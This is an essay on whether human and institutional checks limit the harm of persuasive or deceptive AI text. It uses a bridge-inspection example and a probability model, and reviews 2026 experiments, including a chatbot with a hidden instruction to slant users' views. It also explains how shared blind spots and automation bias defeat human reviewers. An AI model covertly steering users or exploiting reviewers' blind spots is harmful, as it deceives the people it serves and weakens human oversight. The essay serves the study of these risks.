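# Human and institutional friction as a limit on the influence of AI text

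## The argument that AI text must pass through people before it does harm

A language model that only writes text cannot change anything unless somebody reads the text, believes enough of it and acts on it. Many sceptics about the dangers of AI argue that this limits the harm even a persuasive or deceptive system can do, because readers hesitate, other people check, organisations are slow and large decisions happen where outsiders can see them. This is the friction argument. Friction is anything that stops, weakens, delays or corrects the effect of an AI's text before it leads to action. The argument applies to chatbots, research assistants, drafting tools and any other system whose output a person reads before anything happens.

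Suppose a county roads department needs to save money, and an official asks an AI system how often the county should inspect its small bridges. The system writes a twelve-page report recommending inspections every six years instead of every two, because almost none of these bridges has failed in two decades. Every figure in the report is correct, but the reasoning is bad, because the bridges held up thanks to crews who came every two years and repaired what they found.

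The official who reads the report could ignore it, as people often do, but this one likes the saving and writes a proposal. A bridge engineer and someone in finance read the proposal. The engineer might notice that the argument is circular, but a busy engineer who checks only the failure figures would find nothing wrong with them. The head of the department signs, a committee votes, and the new schedule starts with the next budget year, nine months later. Anyone could raise a doubt in those nine months, but nobody does. Two winters later, a resident photographs a support that has rusted through, the local paper prints the picture, and the county closes the bridge and returns to two-year inspections. The harm by then is a closed road, a costly repair and two winters of danger to drivers. That is much less than the harm of a collapse, and an objection at any earlier point would have reduced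 it further.

The report in this story is text output, which is an answer, report, summary or recommendation that takes effect only if a person reads it and acts. Persuasion is the attempt to change other people's minds. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes it as getting people "to do, believe, or say particular things". Deception is narrower, and means text that leads a reader to a false belief because the belief serves some end other than accuracy. If the flaw in the bridge report was an ordinary mistake, the report misled the official without deceiving anyone. If somebody had trained the system to favour spending cuts whatever the evidence, the same twelve pages would be deceptive, and the official could not tell the difference by reading them. An engineer who sees the circular reasoning stops the proposal in either case, but a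 deceptive system may produce more of the flaws that engineers miss than a system making ordinary mistakes would.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. People can show it "despite contradictions", according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. An official who accepts an AI's proposal but would have questioned the same proposal from a junior colleague shows this bias. Large companies know about the problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest firms respond to AI risks, quotes one company document that gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect AI output, and a Salesforce report that warns of amplified errors.

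### The five premises

People usually gesture at the friction argument without spelling it out. It is easier to assess in the form that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used for the opposite side, where six premises lead to the conclusion that powerful AI agents will cause a catastrophe. A reader can then doubt one premise and keep the rest. The friction argument needs five:

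1. Text output affects the world only through people who read it and act.
2. Between the reading and a consequential act stand the reader's own judgement, other readers, organisational review, delay and the visibility of large decisions.
3. Each of these stages stops a good share of the harmful suggestions that reach it.
4. The stages do not all fail together.
5. The stages keep their strength as people use AI more.

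Therefore the harm from AI text stays small, even when the system is persuasive or deceptive.

Premise 1 is close to true by the definition of text output. The argument does not cover software agents that send messages, buy things or run programs themselves, because they act without a person reading their output first.

Premise 2 describes a county government fairly well, but it is a poor description of a person at home. When someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to double a dose of medicine, the only checks before they act are their own judgement and perhaps a pharmacist. The premise also assumes that harm requires somebody to do something new. Suppose the bridge engineer asks the system whether a certain crack matters, and the answer is a mistaken no. The county then does harm by leaving the crack alone, which requires no approval, and its slowness makes matters worse.

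The third premise is an empirical claim, and it doesn't require any single check to be good. Four checks that each let through half of the bad suggestions would together let through one in sixteen, which is why the argument looks so strong in theory. Experience with human experts offers the premise some support. In a comment on the online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one sceptic expects AI systems to end up with roughly the influence that technical advisers have now. In the commenter's view, such advisers often exaggerate the threats from their own field and have quite a bit of influence on decision makers, but are not extremely persuasive.

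Premise 4 is the reason several checks are better than one. The engineer and the finance officer help the county most when they are independent readers, meaning that one's chance of missing the flaw is unrelated to whether the other misses it. If both had pasted the proposal into the system that wrote the original report and asked whether it was sound, all three signatures would have rested on one assessment. Missing the flaw would then have been a shared error, a mistake that several readers make because they rely on the same source, tool or assumption.

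Premise 5 is a forecast, and it could fail slowly, without anyone deciding to drop a check. A county that used AI for one report in 2024 and uses it for most of its paperwork in 2028 may read the later reports less closely, though it may also have learned by then where such reports tend to go wrong.

### The chain as a product

The five premises suggest a calculation. Take all the harmful suggestions that AI systems write for officials in some period, and let

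- E mean that somebody with the power to act on the suggestion reads it (exposure),
- A mean that this reader is inclined to act on it,
- R mean that the proposal gets past review,
- U mean that nobody corrects the decision in time.

The probability that a suggestion ends in harm is then

P(harm) = P(E) × P(A | E) × P(R | E and A) × P(U | E, A and R).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(R | E and A) is the chance that a proposal passes review, given that an official has read it and already wants to carry it out.

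Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI text contains 1,000 harmful suggestions. Officials read half of them and are inclined to act on 20% of those, which produces 100 proposals. Reviewers approve 10% of the proposals, and 30% of the resulting 10 decisions go uncorrected until it is too late. Three of the original 1,000 suggestions therefore cause harm (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003).

The need to reach readers may be the strongest limit on propaganda aimed at the public, but it is easy to forget because discussions of persuasive AI tend to start with someone already reading the text. The International AI Safety Report found limited evidence that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people or that internet users share such content widely, according to Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. This limit does little to protect the county,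 because the official asked for the bridge report, which made the chance of exposure 1.

The conditions in the formula matter a great deal because reviewers see only the proposals that a competent official found convincing. The flaws left in those proposals are the ones that convince people. Giving reviewers a random sample of flawed proposals and counting how many they pass would estimate P(R), not the conditional probability that the formula needs.

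Suppose that of the 500 suggestions officials read, 400 have an obvious flaw and 100 a subtle one, like the circular reasoning about the bridges. Officials fall for 5 per cent of the obvious cases and 80 per cent of the subtle ones, which makes 100 in all, or 0.2 as before. Reviewers never pass an obvious flaw and pass half of the subtle ones. Tested on all 500, they would pass 50, or 0.1, again as before. Those who could still correct the decision afterwards would miss 15 per cent of the obvious flaws and 90 per cent of the subtle ones, which over all 500 comes to 0.3. Every average matches the first calculation. The outcome does not:

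| | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official reads the suggestion | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| The official wants to act on it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Reviewers pass it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 0 | 36 | 36 |

There are now 36 harmful outcomes per 1,000 suggestions instead of 3. The checks fail together because the same flaws are hard for everyone to see, even though nobody in this example is careless or copies anyone else's opinion. Premise 4 denies that this happens on a large scale, and the example shows roughly how much the argument depends on this premise. Anyone who multiplies the four average figures assumes premise 4 without arguing for it.

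The simple product can also overstate the danger. If reviewers look harder at a proposal because it is large, or because the official seems too keen on it, the true conditional probability that they approve it is lower than the average.

The objection from scale is that very many people read text from the same few AI systems. Someone can accept all five premises of the friction argument for any single suggestion and still reject its conclusion, because 0.003 is a rate, and a million harmful suggestions at that rate lead to 3,000 harmful outcomes. The objection also casts doubt on premise 4. Fifty counties that ask one system about bridges may all receive the same circular argument, so an engineer who phones a colleague in the next county for a second opinion may hear it again.

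The objection from reliance challenges premise 5, and through it premises 3 and 4. Reliance means using an AI's output in place of one's own judgement or checking. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a politician who has no reason to single out one false claim from an AI adviser, because the adviser's other surprising claims all turned out to be true. Reliance can matter even if no check fails completely. For example, it might raise the share of readers inclined to act from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of proposals that pass review from 0.1 to 0.3, and the share of decisions that go uncorrected from 0.3 to 0.5. Each stage would still stop at least half of what reaches it, so premise 3 would arguably still hold, but the product would rise from 0.003 to 0.03.

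### Where the dispute came from

The idea of making AI safe by letting it only answer questions is older than chatbots. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was uneasy about the idea and asked whether such a system would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would weigh them as the person asking would. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, called such a system an Oracle AI and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) listed traps, social engineering, "or simply becoming dependent" on the oracle as risks on the human side, but still held that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs.

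Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related case in 2012, in a critique that a discussion forum reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to take it or ignore it. Karnofsky called a system an "agent" if it calculates which action is best and then carries it out, and a "tool" if it makes the same calculation but only shows a person a summary. This is an early form of premise 1, but Karnofsky was reassured for a different reason than the friction argument gives. He thought a tool would have no motive to trick anyone, and that its users could inspect its reasoning. The friction argument is bolder because it is supposed to work even when the system does deceive. Some replies to Karnofsky granted that tools were safer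 but doubted that people would stick to them, because a system that acts by itself is faster.

Other sceptics argued from human stubbornness. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb in October that was published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, and the idea that a brilliant machine could talk people into handing over factories or an internet connection. Cegłowski asked the audience to picture Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about cats and still fail if the cat did not want to go in. An AI on a server would be in the same position, because "It would have to talk to people to get what it wants." The talk is still read, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the cat story in June 2026.

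The cat comparison is a good joke but a weak analogy, because people, unlike cats, understand English and change their plans because of things they read. Cegłowski replied that a very different mind might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. That doubt was reasonable in 2016, but it is less so for systems that learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Jones and Bergen take that training as a reason to think language models are, or could become, powerful tools for persuasion. Experiments can measure how much they persuade people.

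The talk also contains a tension. Cegłowski believed that clever people had argued a good part of Silicon Valley into a silly fear and asked for money to address it. If so, words alone had strongly influenced rich and intelligent people. His advice for resisting such arguments supports the friction argument better than his cat example does. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who make an airtight case that a UFO is coming. A listener may find no hole in the argument and still decline to join, because everything about the visitors suggests a cult. Refusing to act on an argument one cannot rebut is a real form of friction, but here it depends on visible warning signs. A tidy report from software that an official's department has used for two years gives the official no such warning.

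The researcher Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that influence depends not only on intelligence but also on money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness, which people may choose not to grant to AI systems. Among humans, she notes, an IQ of 130 goes with very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage far short of world domination. But in her own sketch of a world where suspicion keeps AI systems weak, they are still very persuasive speakers, and there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power.

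Adam Elkus borrowed the term "friction" from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz in "AI Can't Beat Stupid", a 2023 essay in *The New Atlantis*. Clausewitz used it for what gets in the way of any plan: false information, broken equipment and, above all, other people failing to do what the planner needs. Elkus complained that in stories of AI takeover only the humans run into friction, while the machine succeeds every time, even though it depends on others for every physical act. He pointed to the American public health establishment, which had vast resources but could not get the public to wear masks, and to Uber and Lyft drivers who banded together to trick the companies' pricing software. He conceded that none of this "decisively" refutes the disaster scenarios.

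Elkus's main example, Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, supports a narrower conclusion than the friction argument requires. In his telling, Putin planned almost alone and depended on a chain of informants, spies and senior officers who each told the next person what that person wanted to hear. The plan failed, but the bad information still reached Putin and helped to start a war, and the friction that wrecked his aims did nothing for the people it killed. The mask example has a similar problem, because there the public's stubbornness stopped advice that Elkus evidently thinks was good. Friction is a serious obstacle to a schemer who needs hundreds of people to cooperate in the right order for years. But a bad recommendation about bridges only has to get through once, and it does harm whether or not anyone's plan succeeds.

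## From reading a text to acting on it

The formula for the chain has a single term for the chance that a reader is inclined to act on a text. That term combines several things, and experiments from 2026 suggest that they behave differently.

Suppose a chatbot advises servicing boilers every six months, when once a year would do. This advice costs a man money only if he sees it, believes it, decides to book the extra service, and then calls the engineer. He won't see it if he never asks a chatbot about heating. Even if he believes it, he may never call, because he is busy and his heating works.

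Most experiments on persuasive AI measure only belief. Researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot and ask for their opinion before and after. A ten-point shift in opinion is a real finding, but the researchers arranged the conversation, and nobody had to do anything afterwards.

### The gap between intending and doing

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior across 422 studies. But this correlation doesn't tell us what happens when someone else strengthens a person's intention, as a persuader does. For example, conscientious people may be more likely both to plan to exercise and to exercise, even if the plan itself has little effect.

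Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, and compared what the two groups went on to do. Effects were measured with d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much individuals typically differ from the average). The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, so the effect on behaviour was a little over half the effect on intentions. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group, but outdid only about 64% of them in practice. McDermott (2016) contrasts this result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau that came out differently, so the size of the gap between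 intentions and behaviour is less certain than its existence.

Sheeran and Webb trace most of the gap to "inclined abstainers", people who mean to act and don't. Some forget to do what they intended. In one experiment described in the review, 8% of healthy young participants forgot after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else competed for their attention. Other people miss the right moment, have second thoughts or never get round to a preparatory step.

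The review found that people act on their intentions more often when the action is easy, so this kind of friction should be weak where a reader can act with a click and strong where acting takes a month of phone calls. It also found that intentions based on a person's own view of the outcome lead to action more reliably than those based on social pressure. A chatbot that persuades people with reasons may therefore produce intentions they are more likely to act on.

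This older evidence suggests that AI persuasion would affect people's actions less than their opinions, but findings from 2026 count against that, at least for small actions.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Each participant chatted by text with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most of them, the model was instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. About a fifth talked about something neutral, such as recycling. The petitions came from campaign groups and dealt with causes such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs.

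After the chat, the researchers asked whether the participant wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes could go to a separate web page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press the button. People could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, found that the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, used newer models and prompts designed to produce action, and the increase was 19.7 points. In the first experiment, the conversation also led participants to give the campaign group an extra 4.9% of a small bonus, and made them 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with that group when they could have switched it to another charity. The effect was weakest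 on the most tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the cause. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, and this increase was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

Opinions changed much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. So the signatures cannot simply be the result of a large change in opinion that, as usual, only partly led to action.

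Hackenburg and colleagues also found no reliable correlation in either experiment between how much a version of the conversation changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign added 21.2, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies added 23.7.

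The missing correlation is across versions of the conversation, not across people, so it does not show that people who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, and with so few strategies the result is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.7. But it does undermine the common shortcut of concluding that a model can't get people to do much because it has only a small effect on their opinions. A developer who takes this shortcut has not tested the model's effect on what people do, which is the effect that matters.

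The most useful finding for the friction argument, from an exploratory analysis, is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Many signers therefore agreed with the petition before talking to the AI, and the conversation only had to get them to act.

Many readers already want to do what a text advises, unlike Cegłowski's cat, which doesn't want to go into its carrier. Stubbornness doesn't protect people from advice they were hoping to hear.

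The researchers acknowledge two limits of their experiments. They paid participants for their attention, and signing a petition takes only a minute and brings some unwanted email. The experiments don't show whether a seven-minute chat could change somebody's diet or get them vaccinated. The researchers suspect that the main bottleneck for anyone who wants to use AI this way may be getting people into the conversation.

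### AI against professional persuaders

A large effect is more worrying if it exceeds the effect human persuaders already have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study first appeared in June 2026 and was extended in November. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again.

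The human side included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight paid hours each on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved agreement 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. When 43 of the debaters returned for two long practice sessions against the AI, their results showed no statistically significant improvement.

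The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and pace. A debater's typical message was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half to write, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

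Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This weakens the friction argument, because the reader's own judgement is supposed to be the first check on deceptive text. However, participants were chatting with a stranger about public policy for about £12 an hour, and they had little reason to look anything up. Someone about to spend their own money might check more carefully.

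The last experiment tested action, in the form of donations to the charity Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. After a chat with a canvasser or with the model Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was a little over three times the canvassers' in the paper's November version and "nearly 3x" in the June version, which is the figure Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 462*. The AI persuaded more people to give and got more from those who gave.

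The sums were small, participants had only just received the pound, and most people think giving to Save the Children is good. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation "consequential but low-stakes" and say that AI's persuasiveness may be different for large or recurring gifts. In older research, people were less likely to follow through on their intentions when the action was harder. That is a reason to expect weaker effects for larger gifts, but the donation test doesn't show how quickly the effects would weaken.

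The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation test received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their chat, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others. Signatures and payments made before the effect fades are not undone, so a persuasive conversation is a bigger risk when the reader can act on it the same day than when an organisation will decide months later.

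### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

All of these experiments guaranteed exposure by paying people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code and generate images, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, to get comfortable with it.

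The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the stealth group, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everybody. It could do so only where the subject fitted naturally, at most once in a conversation and in a sentence or two. The second group had the same assistant without the instruction. The third group also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

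Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to make stealth persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up in talk about jobs, taxes or automation. They also paid participants $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested conversation topics on the home page. After eight weeks, 40% of the group still had not seen a mention. The assistant brought it up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

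| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Rise in "trying to persuade me" ratings | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
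| Rise in "felt biased" ratings | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

The stealth effect on opinion was barely statistically significant. The one-point shift in the vote was not significant, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to +3.7 points.

Stealth persuasion failed only partly because people rarely encountered it. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. If lack of exposure were the whole explanation, this figure should be close to 0.36. Missed encounters therefore explain a factor of about two, and something else has to explain a further factor of about five.

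Part of the tenfold gap between the overt and stealth effects is surely that a sentence or two about basic income, in the middle of help with a budget, is a much weaker push than a whole conversation on the subject. Timing probably matters too. The researchers asked the overt group for their opinions immediately after the conversation, but people in the stealth group might have seen the last mention weeks before. Among participants who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice as large. That comparison was made after the fact and involves people who may differ in other ways, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted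 until then.

The weekly surveys also found no detectable shift in any week and no upward trend. This is limited evidence against a cumulative effect, since many participants met their first mention only in September, near the end. A better test used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so it remains unknown whether twenty would have a cumulative effect.

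The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial limit on such persuasion, because a company that pushed harder would have a larger effect but would also drive away more users. They add that outsiders could detect such a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers become political.

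This check looks rather weak, however. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. They had also read at sign-up that they might encounter persuasive information, a warning that ordinary users don't get.

Some features of the design, such as the easy topic, the payments and the extra prompts about the economy, probably exaggerate the danger. Others may understate it, since the instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or feed them slanted sources. Velez and colleagues point out that even a tiny effect, added up across many readers, could matter in a close election. For the single reader, their result agrees with an earlier review of AI in elections, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, which lists the difficulty of reaching people as one reason mass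 persuasion is hard.

### The prediction about self-interest

People now often contrast these results with a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

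AI clearly outperformed trained humans (world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers), but the prediction was also about persuading people to act against their own interest. Someone who signs a petition for a cause they already support is not doing that, and someone who gives 21 pence of a windfall to a children's charity barely is. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint about an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They wrote that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test need not show whether AI could talk anyone into something dangerous. By that standard, the experiments of 2026 did not test the prediction.

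The reasoning behind it has fared worse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that humans were already close to the best possible performance at persuasion, and that human slowness matters only in a few areas, such as chess. In text conversations, slowness turned out to account for most of the debaters' disadvantage. They partly allowed for this in the essay, acknowledging that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limits, such as limited patience.

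It also said that the prediction held especially for humans with simple automated tools, and the debating experiments disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, replying to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that evolution never pushed humans towards the best possible performance at tasks like forecasting. They said that human ability comes from tools, including AI, and not from biology, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. This may be a sensible way to think about human ability, but it makes the prediction very hard to disprove. It also doesn't help readers, who are misled just as much by a fundraiser using AI as by AI alone.

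The bigger problem is that the prediction would give limited protection even if it were true. Harmful text rarely recommends something that readers can see is bad for them. Deception makes a harmful act look sensible. The man with the boiler thinks he is looking after it, and the roads official thinks the new schedule will save money and please the department. If "against their own self-interest" includes people who have the facts wrong, a persuader only needs to make the reader believe a false claim, and the readers in the debating experiments hardly noticed false claims. If it covers only people who know what they are giving up, the prediction is much more plausible but tells us little about deceptive advice.

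### When the reader asked for the advice

Together, the experiments suggest that inertia protects readers well against arguments they didn't seek out. Most such arguments never reach them, and those that do are short and soon forgotten. Inertia protects people much less once they are in a sustained conversation on the subject, and they then take small actions quite readily.

People who ask for advice start the conversation on purpose, but few do so about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Everyday questions about money and work were more common on the researchers' own platform, at 4.5% of conversations. In those cases the user chooses the subject and wants a full answer.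 The user has often already decided to act and only needs to know what to do, so hardly anyone drops out at the steps where the experiments lose the most people.

The main remaining obstacle is then whether the reader believes the text, and it may be a weak one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that somebody consulting a capable AI adviser will usually have good reason to trust it, so the difficulty is noticing the one answer that is wrong. The essay says people miss this when they picture the AI as a salesman, whose customers are on guard. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement, but it fits the roads official rather well.

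The closest measurement comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on their platform before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half the participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches towards sources that agreed. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the stealth effect in the main experiment and about half the overt effect. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

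Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the slanted version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This part of the effect lasted longer than most. In advice, a wrong idea of what experts think could do a lot of damage, because people use it to judge whatever they read next. However, the pilot measured only opinions, and participants discussed social media for pay rather than to make a decision.

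AI advice could influence people making real decisions either more or less than it influences paid volunteers. Somebody with money or health at stake has more reason to check an answer than a volunteer has, and usually knows more about the situation than the AI does. But the extra signatures in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments came mostly from people who were already sympathetic, and people who ask for advice are often sympathetic to one of the possible answers. If the same pattern holds for advice, a roads official with a tight budget will be sceptical of an AI that wrongly recommends more bridge inspections, but will put up very little resistance to one that wrongly recommends fewer. Testing this would mean giving slanted answers to people who had asked about a decision of their own and recording what they then did. None of the three experiments did that, and an ethics board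 might well refuse to allow it for any important decision.

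## Whether several readers catch what one reader misses

A roads official who wants to save money is a poor check on advice to inspect bridges less often. But an engineer, a finance officer, the head of the department and a committee also read the proposal, and a deceptive text has to fool all of them. This should be much harder than fooling one person, because any reader who sees the flaw can warn the others.

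The jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, gives this idea some mathematical support. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above half, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate.

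The theorem works because independent people tend to make their mistakes on different questions, so the others can outvote whoever is wrong. Five people who always make the same mistakes are no more accurate as a group than any one of them alone.

People who review a proposal often don't vote, and one objection may be enough to start a second look, which supports the argument that friction limits the influence of AI text. Suppose each of five independent readers has only a 30% chance of spotting a subtle flaw. A majority would spot it 16% of the time, but at least one reader would spot it 83% of the time. Acting on a single objection also produces more false alarms, and it works only if colleagues take a lone objector seriously. It depends on the readers' independence as much as voting does.

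### Five readers with a shared blind spot

Suppose each of five readers misses half of all flaws. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or 3.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of flaws are invisible to all five, while each reader still misses half of all flaws overall. Let v be the chance that a reader misses one of the visible flaws. Then

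0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × v = 0.5, so v = 0.375.

All five miss a flaw either because it is invisible or because each of them happens to overlook a visible one:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵ = 0.206, or 20.6%.

More generally, if s is the share of invisible flaws, m is each reader's overall miss rate and n is the number of readers, the chance that everyone misses a flaw is

s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))ⁿ.

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but s stays where it is.

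| Number of readers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Testing each reader alone would not reveal the blind spot, and testing them in pairs would give only weak evidence of it. All five readers miss a flaw more than six times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The fifth reader misses half of all flaws, but 95% of those the other four also missed.

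Asking everyone to read more carefully hardly helps. If each reader's overall miss rate fell to 40% because they caught more of the visible flaws, the five readers together would still miss 20.1% of all flaws.

Several readers can all miss the same problem if the document leaves it out. If the twelve pages about the bridges don't mention the repairs, anyone who reads only those pages won't learn of them, whatever their profession. Readers also lose independence when they ask the same AI whether the report is sound, or when they defer to whoever read it first. If a finance officer signs because the engineer has signed, the second signature is no further evidence that the report is sound. People may also read less carefully because they believe someone else will check.

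### Two people watching one machine

Long before chatbots, Skitka (2000) found in *Automation bias and errors* that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid had not flagged. They were also as likely to follow the aid when other information contradicted it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In a simple flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and maps were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If each member of a pair had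 caught wrong instructions independently, and either could have stopped the response, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the six.

The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so each crew had less than two people's full attention on the instructions. Participants who had learned about these two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people to verify every instruction did not significantly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display.

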